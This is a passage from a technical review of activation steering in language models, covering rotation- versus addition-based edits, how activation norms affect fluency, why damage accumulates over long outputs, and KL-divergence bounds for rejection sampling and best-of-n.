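Rotating activations in a fixed plane did much less damage than rotating them in a plane that contains the activation, although both methods preserve the norm. In Llama 3.1, the unedited model's answers had a perplexity of 14.9. Across all angles, perplexity peaked at 15.7 with the fixed plane and 62.2 with the plane containing the activation. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, perplexity started at 2.2 and peaked at 2.3 and 35.1, respectively. This is probably because rotation in a plane that contains the activation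 can replace all of it. At an angle of zero, only the refusal direction is left. The fixed plane contains only a small part of a typical activation, so the rest is unchanged.

Even within the fixed plane, rotation often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles in the two 3-billion-parameter models, and the Llama model replied to English prompts with refusal phrases in various languages. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent. Vu and Nguyen attribute the difference to interference, which they expect to be worse in small models. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards refusal made perplexity lower and more stable.

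The other well-known version comes from You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*. It uses Slerp, the direct rotation towards a target that served as the comparison for COAST. If $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the steering vector, the edited activation is

$$h' = r \left( \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin \theta} \cdot \frac{h}{r} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin \theta}\, s \right)$$

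where $t$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the activation points exactly along $s$). For $\theta = 90°$ and $t = 0.5$, both fractions are 0.71. Addition at a strength of 1 gives the same direction, but with a norm of $1.41r$ instead of $r$.

You et al. expected rotation to help because normalisation already makes direction matter more than size, and because addition changes the size by an amount that nobody controls, since it depends on $c$. They also compared the norms of activations on truthful and false answers in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. The averages differed by less than 1% at every layer, so the norm didn't distinguish truthful answers from false ones.

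On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their rotation method raised that model's multiple-choice accuracy from 34% to 50%, while adding a mean-difference vector raised it to 36%. They scored open-ended answers by multiplying the share judged truthful by the share judged informative. That score rose from 48 to 55 with rotation and to 50 with addition. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 74 to 78 with rotation and fell to 68 with addition.

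But the method also has a gate that sets the strength for each token and skips tokens whose activations don't point towards falsehood. Qwen's answers kept their quality even at a strength of 1.0 with the gate, but got sharply worse past 0.6 without it. The gate therefore accounts for some of the advantage over addition, at least at high strengths.

Rotation can also go badly wrong even when it preserves the norm exactly. You et al. raised the strength in the base version of Llama 3.1, using a looser gate. At the highest setting, the share of truthful answers had risen from 38% to 97%, but the share of informative ones had fallen from 96% to 12%. Keeping the norm fixed therefore doesn't ensure that answers stay useful. The uninformative answers may still have been fluent, since a reply like "I have no comment" would count as uninformative.

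### Separating angle from norm

Rotation and addition differ in more than the norm, so comparing them can't isolate the norm's effect. Aparin and Gaintseva isolated it using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they computed a mean-difference vector and applied it at every token, three quarters of the way through the model's layers.

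To find where the concepts are encoded, they first trained linear classifiers to recognise them from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length 1, and from the norm alone. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% respectively. Across all 28 combinations, scaling to length 1 never changed accuracy by more than a percentage point, and the norm alone gave between 45% and 58%, close to chance. These concepts are evidently encoded in the activation's direction, which is the assumption behind rotation.

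The next experiment compared six kinds of edit, which differ in whether they preserve the activation's norm and whether they give every token the same final cosine, $\gamma$, with the steering vector.

| Edit | What it does | Keeps the norm? | Same cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds the same vector everywhere | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | Adds the vector, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
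| Matched addition | Chooses $\alpha$ for each token to reach $\gamma$ | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Rotates each activation to reach $\gamma$ | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Rotates each activation by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation with scaling | Rotates to reach $\gamma$, then multiplies the norm by $\beta$ | Only if $\beta = 1$ | Yes |

For an activation at right angles to the steering vector, a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an edit strength of 0.1, a cosine of 0.5 to 0.58, and a cosine of 0.7 to 0.98.

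Matched addition and spherical steering give exactly the same direction and differ only in norm. At low $\gamma$ they performed about equally well. At high $\gamma$, spherical steering had much higher perplexity and lower accuracy on MMLU. The last edit in the table isolates the effect of the norm most cleanly:

$$h' = \beta r \left( \gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\, v \right)$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the activation's component perpendicular to $s$. Changing $\beta$ changes only the norm. The next table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, averaged over models and datasets, and the gain on the task the edit was meant to improve.

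| Cosine $\gamma$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 1.1$ | $\beta = 1.2$ | Task gain at $\beta = 1$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, setting the norm to 1.2 times the original reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. The task gain varied by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. Strictly preserving the norm is therefore the wrong choice for strong edits.

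This has limited practical importance, though, because the norm matters most when the edit has already ruined the model. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity is at least 83 times its normal value whatever the norm, and the task gain is smaller than at 0.3. A sensible user would choose a cosine close to 0.3, which gives most of the gain and where changing the norm barely affects perplexity.

Like Raj, Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity by how well the edited model predicts existing Wikipedia text. They didn't score the fluency of what the models wrote. Perplexity rose even more than average in the 70-billion-parameter model (19-fold at a cosine of 0.5 with the norm kept), whereas Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their quality better. The different measures may explain the conflict. A larger model usually starts with a lower perplexity, so the same final value is a bigger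 multiple of where it started.

A further test kept the norm and the cosine fixed and turned only the remaining content, $v$, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.2, and by more when the turn followed directions in which activations vary a lot. The test covered only a few combinations of model and dataset, but it is good evidence that an edit can do damage by changing only an activation's direction.

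### When restoring the norm makes no difference

Plain addition and renormalised addition also differ only in norm, yet they gave very similar results at every strength. Fixed-angle rotation preserves the norm, as renormalised addition does, but had much higher perplexity at strong settings. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the spread of the edit across tokens matters more here than the norm.

The first token's unusually large activation may be part of the reason, although they don't test this. Adding a vector hardly changes that activation's direction, but a fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other token's, as would any edit that brings every token to the same cosine. Later tokens tend to attend heavily to the first token, so turning its activation could disturb the rest of the text.

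These results also make it harder to say why COAST and Slerp did better than plain addition. Besides keeping the norm fixed, they bring every activation to a chosen cosine, which addition doesn't do. Their advantage may come mostly from this more even effect rather than from the fixed norm.

### Why a larger norm might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information a token can hold. At a cosine of 0.7 with the norm kept, the remaining content shrinks to a length of $0.71r$. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 raises that length to $0.86r$. On their account, this leaves more room for the other information the model needs to write coherently.

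The difficulty is that the next layer normalises its input, so it receives exactly the same numbers whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose it computes an output $o$. The stream then becomes

$$\beta h + o = \beta \left( h + \frac{o}{\beta} \right)$$

Each later layer normalises its input, which removes any overall factor of $\beta$, and so does the final normalisation before the logits. Multiplying the norm by $\beta$ therefore has the same effect on the output as dividing everything that later layers add by $\beta$ (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). With $\beta = 1.2$, those additions are in effect 17% smaller. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes the same tendency in unedited models, where a growing norm makes it harder for later layers to change the residual stream.

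This equivalence follows from the architecture, but the explanation for why less influence should help is an inference that none of these studies tested on edits. After a strong edit, later layers receive a badly distorted input, so much of what they add is probably wrong, and reducing it would preserve more of what earlier layers computed. After a weak edit, later layers still add mostly useful information, so reducing it should do slight harm.

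The results fit this pattern. At a cosine of 0.1, keeping or reducing the norm gave the lowest perplexity in 51 of 70 runs. The largest norm was best in 40 of 70 runs at 0.3 and in 62 of 70 at 0.5. The capacity explanation doesn't obviously explain why a larger norm would do harm at weak settings, which slightly favours the alternative, although the average difference there was tiny (1.10 against 1.12). The two explanations could be partly compatible if "room" only means that the original content is large enough to survive what later layers add to it.

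If the alternative is right, the best norm should depend on the layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, layers in the second half change the stream much less relative to its norm than earlier layers do, except for the last few. Aparin and Gaintseva edited only at three quarters of the depth, where the model had presumably finished most of its computation. An edit near the bottom leaves far more of the computation to later layers, so weakening them would probably do more damage.

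It would also mean that plain addition partly limits its own damage. At an edit strength of 1, addition multiplies the norm by 1.41, so later layers have 71% of the influence they would have after a rotation to the same angle. That could be why matched addition did better than spherical steering at high $\gamma$.

### Norm restoration combined with other corrections

The method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the norm and produces better text, which seems to suggest the opposite, but the tests don't isolate the effect of restoring the norm. The researchers switched it on and off together with a repetition penalty and a limit that kept the activation's component along the steering vector between 0 and 40. In tests on reducing toxicity in Gemma 2, switching on all three cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds.

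The limit can weaken the edit. With a coefficient of 35, as for this task in Gemma, plain addition would push the component above 40 whenever it started above 5, and the limit would remove the excess. The researchers used the same steering vector and coefficient with and without the corrections, but the effect on toxicity may still have differed. Since restoring the norm after addition changed little in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, the limit and the repetition penalty probably account for most of the improvement.

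## Why does the damage build up over a long text?

People usually apply a steering vector at every token, and each token the model generates depends on all the earlier ones. An edit that barely affects a single token could therefore seriously damage a 300-token text. There is good evidence that edits have lasting effects and that repetition loops reinforce themselves, but weaker evidence that this feedback causes most of the damage.

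### How an edit reaches later tokens

The damage builds up partly through attention. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and stores them in the attention cache (also called the KV cache). The key determines how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is the information they get from it. Above the edited layer, the model computes keys and values from altered activations, and those keys and values stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

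An edit also affects later tokens through the text the model has already written. If the edit makes the model write "wonderful" instead of "fine", "wonderful" becomes context for every later token and would influence them even if the edit stopped there.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) argues that small edits compound because each one spreads up through the layers and forward into later tokens, which are then edited too. It proposes changing the cached keys and values just once, after the model has read the prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this raised accuracy on science questions from 83.1% to 85.6%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary steering, but slightly lowered accuracy on school mathematics. These scores don't show whether ordinary steering does more damage as a text gets longer.

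The cache carries some trace of an edit. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept vector while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation. After they removed the vector, the model could still detect the injection when asked about it. The text of the first turn was fixed in advance, so the information must have come through the cache.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured how much such traces matter, using a vector that discourages a reasoning model from doubting its own work. The edit was as large as the activation, but applied only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. For tokens right after an edited break, the edit changed the probability by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and for those tokens the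 median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, with 99.1% of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. In a separate test, repetition did not rise over the course of the answers.

Strong edits at a few positions therefore have almost no effect on later tokens through the cache. An edit at every token changes far more of the cache, and Vitenko cites earlier work in which such edits made conversations incoherent after a few turns. Keeping the tokens the same also excludes any effect of changed words.

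Those effects can be large. When Vitenko reversed the vector to encourage doubt, applying it at a quarter of the original strength raised the number of doubting paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2. Full strength added about 195, and 55% of answers hit the length limit, compared with 0.75% without the edit. Feedback probably contributed, since each extra paragraph ends in another break, where the edit pushes the model towards doubt again.

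Some evidence also suggests that steered text drifts towards the concept. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), the similarity between a steered text's activations and its steering vector rose with token position. The trend was weaker but still present after paraphrasing. This pattern would appear if altered words made similar words more likely later, but it might also appear because later tokens have more preceding text from which to identify the topic.

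### From a favoured word to a loop

Suppose someone edits a model's activations towards praise while it writes a restaurant review. According to the theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a moderate edit makes many of the target words more likely, but a stronger one makes most of them less likely again as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. For example, a moderate edit might raise the probability of "excellent", "delicious" and "wonderful", while a stronger one might give nearly all the probability to "wonderful".

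Once "wonderful" has appeared several times, the repetition itself makes the model more likely to write it again, in addition to the effect of the edit. Language models tend to continue repetitions even without an edit. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed that the probability of a repeated sentence rises almost steadily with the number of earlier repeats. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and showed that even one repeated token can trigger it.

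*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes how a loop becomes hard to escape. The next-token probabilities look fairly normal at first, but the model becomes more confident with each repeat. One possible cause is that the training data contain a few texts that repeat forever. Suppose one text in a thousand is a pure loop, and that in other texts a given phrase follows itself 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies gives a first repeat a probability of 0.10. Each repeat is ten times as likely in a pure loop as in other texts, so after three repeats the two kinds of text are equally likely and the probability of a fourth is 0.55. After five repeats, the probability of another is 0.99.

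In this example, the unedited model has about a 1 in 500 chance of writing three repeats in a row. If an edit raises the probability of each repeat to 0.5, the chance is 1 in 8. Once the three repeats are in the text, the loop no longer depends much on the edit, so removing the edit might not end it. The carrot loops that Macocco and colleagues saw may have started this way.

A loop can repeat words other than the concept's name. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) distinguishes several mechanisms behind repetition and notes that models, especially small ones, may repeat themselves when they are uncertain what comes next. An edit that leaves the model with no clearly good next token could therefore make it loop on almost any phrase.

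### How small divergences add up

Let $q$ be the edited model's distribution over whole texts and $p$ the base distribution. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and everything written before position $t$. Now average both sides over texts from the edited model. The left side becomes the KL divergence of the whole text. On the right, averaging over the next token gives the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which we then average over the preceding text:

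$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \big) \Big]$$

The KL divergence between the edited and unedited models grows with the length of the text because, by the chain rule, the expected divergences at each token add up. Suppose an edit adds 0.1 nats per token on average, about as much as raising one word's probability from 0.5 to 0.72. Over 300 tokens, the total is 30 nats. A text with a log ratio of 30 is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as likely under the edited model as under the unedited one. For best-of-n, the limit on KL divergence depends on the number of candidates, not their length.

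A large divergence doesn't necessarily make the text bad. A prompt that asks for an answer in French would cause a divergence far above 0.1 nats per token, but the answer could still be fluent.

Even without feedback, the total divergence grows linearly with length if every token adds 0.1 nats. Feedback can also raise the divergence per token, because the average is taken over text that the edited model wrote. If the divergence per token rose evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 nats over the 300 tokens, the total would be 90 nats. But in a loop, the divergence per token can fall even though the text is ruined, once the unedited model also gives the next repeat a high probability.

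Long texts are also riskier because each token is another chance for something to go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of starting a loop that never ends, 26% of 300-token texts and 78% of 1,500-token texts will contain such a loop.

### Editing a random share of tokens

The most direct way to limit accumulation is to edit less often. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, researchers edited each token with probability $p$ and kept the strength at the value they had chosen for editing every token. In Llama 3.1, editing half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, editing 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the results depended more on the task:

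| Share of tokens edited | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Making half the edits produced most of the reduction in toxicity but less than half of the increase in fear. In the toxicity task, Gemma's perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens edited.

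The researchers also tried editing only the first 32 tokens. When they did this in 90% of texts, which amounted to 27% of all tokens, toxicity fell by 0.230, more than when edits to a similar share of tokens were spread at random. Early edits evidently influence what comes later, though this test can't show how much of that influence comes through the cache and how much through the altered words.

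Skipping tokens at a fixed strength also weakens the edit overall, so a weaker edit at every token might have preserved as much fluency. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength. In the 30-nat example, editing half the tokens would reduce the total to about 15 nats, while halving the strength at every token would reduce it to about 7.5. The best strength also rose as the share of edited tokens fell, which offsets some of the benefit of skipping tokens. Every run also included a repetition penalty, which probably hid some loops.

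### Setting the strength by the input

Choosing where to edit should work better than editing at random. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) first records activations on prompts where the model already shows the wanted behaviour. It reduces these to their main directions of variation and measures how far a new activation is from the group, relative to how much the group varies in each direction. At each token, it uses the largest editing strength that keeps the activation within the range that contains 95% of the group. If no strength does this, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to that range.

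Vogels and colleagues compared this with mean-difference vectors at fixed multipliers and with MERA, an earlier method that sets the edit's strength from a classifier's predicted error. The control score in the table is the share of unwanted answers that an edit corrected, or, if negative, the share of good answers that it spoiled. The figures are averages over six models on three open-ended tasks.

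| Method | Control score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering had far more effect than the fixed edits, with slightly higher perplexity. Raising the fixed multiplier made both scores worse. MERA also adapts the strength of its edits to the input, but it did worst of all, so adapting the strength doesn't help if the rule for setting it is poor. MERA's rule had been calibrated on a different task, spam detection.

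In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) separate when to edit from which edit to make. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. At each token, DSAS multiplies the edit by the classifier's output, which is between 0 and 1. If earlier edits have already made the text harmless, the classifier's output falls and the edit weakens, whereas steering with a fixed vector continues at the same strength.

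The table shows mean-difference vectors without and with DSAS. For each, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity the most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

| Model | Toxicity (%): unedited / fixed / DSAS | Perplexity: unedited / fixed / DSAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 25.5 / 13.7 / 8.6 | 13.7 / 14.3 / 14.2 |
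| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 18.5 / 4.5 / 3.5 | 14.8 / 15.5 / 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 29.4 / 14.2 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 11.1 / 11.0 |

DSAS reduced toxicity further at the same or slightly lower perplexity. That perplexity was measured on Wikipedia sentences, which are rarely toxic, so it mainly reflects the harm from needless edits. It is weak evidence of how fluent the detoxified answers were.

In one example, DSAS prevented damage when the prompt was unrelated to the concept being removed, but not when the prompt was about that concept. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons. With the fixed vector, the story turned into a discussion of computer code. With DSAS, at twice the nominal strength, it remained a story about an old man and his children. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the text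 with DSAS drifted into file names.

### Checking edits against the unedited model

Another approach compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's at every step. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the cached keys of the user's instructions by 100 to change how the model attends to them, rather than adding the usual vector. They accept the edit at a given step only if the unedited model gives the edited model's top token at least half the probability it gives its own top token. Otherwise they halve the number of edited layers and try again, until an edit passes or no layers are left to edit.

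If the unedited model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.4, "wonderful" 0.25 and "19" 0.001, the threshold is 0.2. An edit passes if it makes "wonderful" the most likely token, but not if it makes "19" the most likely.

Llama 3.1 fully followed the instructions in 78.8% of prompts, up from 73.5%. A judge rated its text quality at 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 without the edit. Strong edits with no check sharply reduced accuracy, and adding the check to two other steering methods recovered much of their lost performance. Rejecting bad edits therefore prevents damage, at least for edits that work through attention.

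The check can stop a loop from starting, but it probably can't end one. The unedited model scores each token based on the text so far, including earlier words that the edit changed. Once a loop has begun, the model may therefore assign a high probability to the next repeat.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, set one strength in advance by limiting the KL divergence per token. For a steering vector of length 1 and a multiplier $\gamma$, they prove that

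$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}a^2\gamma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}aL\gamma^3 + \tfrac{1}{16}L^2\gamma^4$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the next-token distributions before and after the edit. The sensitivity $a$ is how fast the logits change along the vector, and $L$ limits how fast that sensitivity itself changes. If $L$ is negligible, the largest multiplier allowed by a budget of $\varepsilon$ nats is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$. With their budget of 0.001 nats and a sensitivity of 0.1, that is 0.63.

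They used the method to make mathematical reasoning more concise. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average length fell from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Across a range of strengths, accuracy began to drop near the computed limit. They didn't measure fluency directly, although badly broken reasoning would presumably have led to more wrong answers.

By the chain rule, 0.001 nats per token over 3,984 tokens adds up to only about 4 nats. This average is over unedited texts because the base distribution comes first here. The total isn't guaranteed, because Azizi and colleagues estimated $a$ and $L$ from 50 activations, and the proof doesn't account for earlier edits stored in the cache.

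### Is build-up the main cause?

The gains from DSAS show that unneeded edits cause part of the damage, but not that build-up is the main cause, because skipping those edits would help even if damage at one token had no effect on the next. The same is true of rejecting bad edits or limiting their strength.

When Vogels and colleagues tested refusal with one-token answers, MERA corrected every unwanted answer from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On open-ended requests, it corrected 1%, with a perplexity of 18.1, and one answer broke down into repetitions of "Here". Vogels and colleagues blame strong edits that accumulate over many tokens. But the two tests used different questions, and a model can get a one-token answer right even if it can no longer write a sentence.

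Results in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggest that build-up is not the main cause of the damage. The paper treats corrupted text as a sign that an edit has reached a critical strength, and it uses different maximum multipliers depending on which tokens are edited. In Gemma, the maximum was 50 both for editing only the last prompt token and for editing every output token. In Llama, it was 80 for both. If these maxima mark where text breaks down, editing hundreds of output tokens was no more damaging than editing a single prompt token, which is hard to explain if build-up causes most of the harm. The maximum for editing all prompt tokens was only 5, perhaps because those edits distort the model's record of what the user asked.

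## Why does choosing among whole outputs keep them fluent?

Rejection sampling and best-of-n can change how often each of the unmodified model's texts reaches the user, but only by a limited factor. That limit doesn't depend on the length of the text, whereas the effect of an edit made at every token does. So a text that the model almost never writes stays rare unless the selection is extremely strict.

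### Why rare failures stay rare

Let $p$ be the base distribution and $q$ the distribution of outputs after selection. Suppose that no text becomes more than $M$ times as likely, so the density ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ is never above $M$. Now let $B$ be any set of texts, such as all the incoherent ones. Adding up over the set gives

$$q(B) = \sum_{y \in B} q(y) \le M \sum_{y \in B} p(y) = M\,p(B)$$

If 0.1% of the base model's outputs are incoherent and $M$ is 16, at most 1.6% of the selected outputs are incoherent. The inequality holds for every set of texts, so it applies even if nobody can define or detect incoherence. It also applies to measures of fluency such as perplexity. If 0.1% of base outputs have a perplexity above 60, at most 1.6% of selected outputs do.

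A limit on the KL divergence protects fluency much less than a limit on the density ratio does. The divergence is an average, so it can be modest even if a few incoherent texts become hundreds of times as likely. A KL limit of 1.84 nats, the most that best-of-16 can cause, alone would let the incoherent share rise from 0.1% to about 36%. The limit on the density ratio keeps that share to at most 1.6%.

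### Rejection sampling

Suppose the method accepts a draft $y$ with probability $A(y)$, and let $a$ be the share of all drafts that it accepts. The chance that a given draft is $y$ and gets accepted is $p(y)A(y)$. Rejected drafts have no effect on the result, so the output has the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,A(y)}{a} \le \frac{p(y)}{a}$$

The density ratio is therefore at most $1/a$. With a pass-or-fail test, every output that passes has a ratio of exactly $1/a$, so the KL divergence is $-\ln a$.

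If half of a model's restaurant reviews are positive, returning only the positive ones doubles the probability of each and gives a divergence of 0.69 nats from the original distribution. If 0.1% of all the reviews are incoherent, at most 0.2% of the returned ones will be, and only if every incoherent review is positive. If only one review in a hundred is positive, the divergence is 4.6 nats and up to 10% of the returned reviews could be incoherent.

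No other method that always returns a positive review can stay closer to the base model, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains. Let $p_*$ be the base distribution restricted to texts that pass, and let $q$ be any distribution whose outputs all pass. Since $p_*(y) = p(y)/a$ for those texts,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_*) - \ln a$$

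The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ is $p_*$. So even an edit that always produced a positive review would have a larger divergence than $p_*$, unless it also kept the relative odds of all the positive reviews the same.

The share $a$ is often unknown. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the divergence without it. If the method discards $k$ drafts before accepting one, the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ is an unbiased estimate of $-\ln a$. A single estimate is noisy, but the average over many runs approaches the true value.

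### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a text $y$ only if $y$ is among the n drafts. Each draft is $y$ with probability $p(y)$, so the chance that at least one is $y$ is at most $n\,p(y)$. The density ratio is therefore at most n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove the same limit by comparing best-of-n with a random choice from the n drafts. My argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the limit holds for any way of choosing among n drafts, including picking the worst.

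The KL divergence takes one more step. Rank every text by the share $u$ of base outputs that score below it, so that $u = 0.9$ means the text beats 90% of them. If rewards are all different and no single text is at all likely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for base outputs. The highest of n such ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the density ratio of a text with rank $u$. Averaging its logarithm over selected outputs gives

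$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, selection makes only texts in roughly the top 17% more likely. The very best become 16 times as likely, which is the largest increase possible, while a text of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The table shows the limits for several values of n. The last column is based on the exact chance that at least one of the n drafts is incoherent, assuming that 0.1% of base outputs are.

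| n | Density ratio at most | KL divergence at most (nats) | Incoherent outputs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |

These numbers don't depend on the length of the text. Best-of-256 stays within 4.55 nats whether a review is 300 tokens long or 3,000, while the edit in the earlier example had already reached 30 nats after 300 tokens.

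### A formula that turned out to be an upper bound

For several years, researchers used $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n drafts are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The good output can at most double in probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large n gets. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

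A proof in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains why. A base output can be produced by drawing a random rank and looking up the text at that rank. Best-of-n looks up the text at the highest of n random ranks. Applying the same lookup to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the texts is at most the divergence between the ranks. (Mroueh uses exponential random variables, but uniformly distributed ranks work equally well.) The two divergences are equal if each rank has its own text. In the two-output model, half of all ranks lead to the same text, so the lookup removes most of the divergence.

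The correction hardly matters for long texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no review has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The correction matters for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where most drafts are the same. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula already had a large error for such prompts at n of about 20.

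They also propose an estimate that uses the base model's probability $\varepsilon$ of the chosen output:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \left( \ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n} \right) + \bigl(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr) \ln \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this reduces to the old formula. In the two-output model, it gives almost exactly $\ln 2$ when $n$ is large. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with this.

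Studies that plotted reward against the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the base model, so its true curves are at least as good as the published ones.

### The most reward for a given divergence

When the reward is a score and not a pass or fail, there is a trade-off between gaining reward and staying close to the base model. The best possible trade-off comes from the tilted distribution,

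$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength. To see why, take any other distribution $q$ and write out its divergence from the tilted one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \ln Z$$

The same equation holds with $p_\lambda$ in place of $q$, and its left side is then zero. Subtracting one from the other removes $\ln Z$:

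$$\lambda \left( \mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_q[r] \right) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

If $q$ is no further from the base model than the tilted distribution $p_\lambda$ is, the right side is positive unless $q = p_\lambda$, so $p_\lambda$ has the higher average reward.

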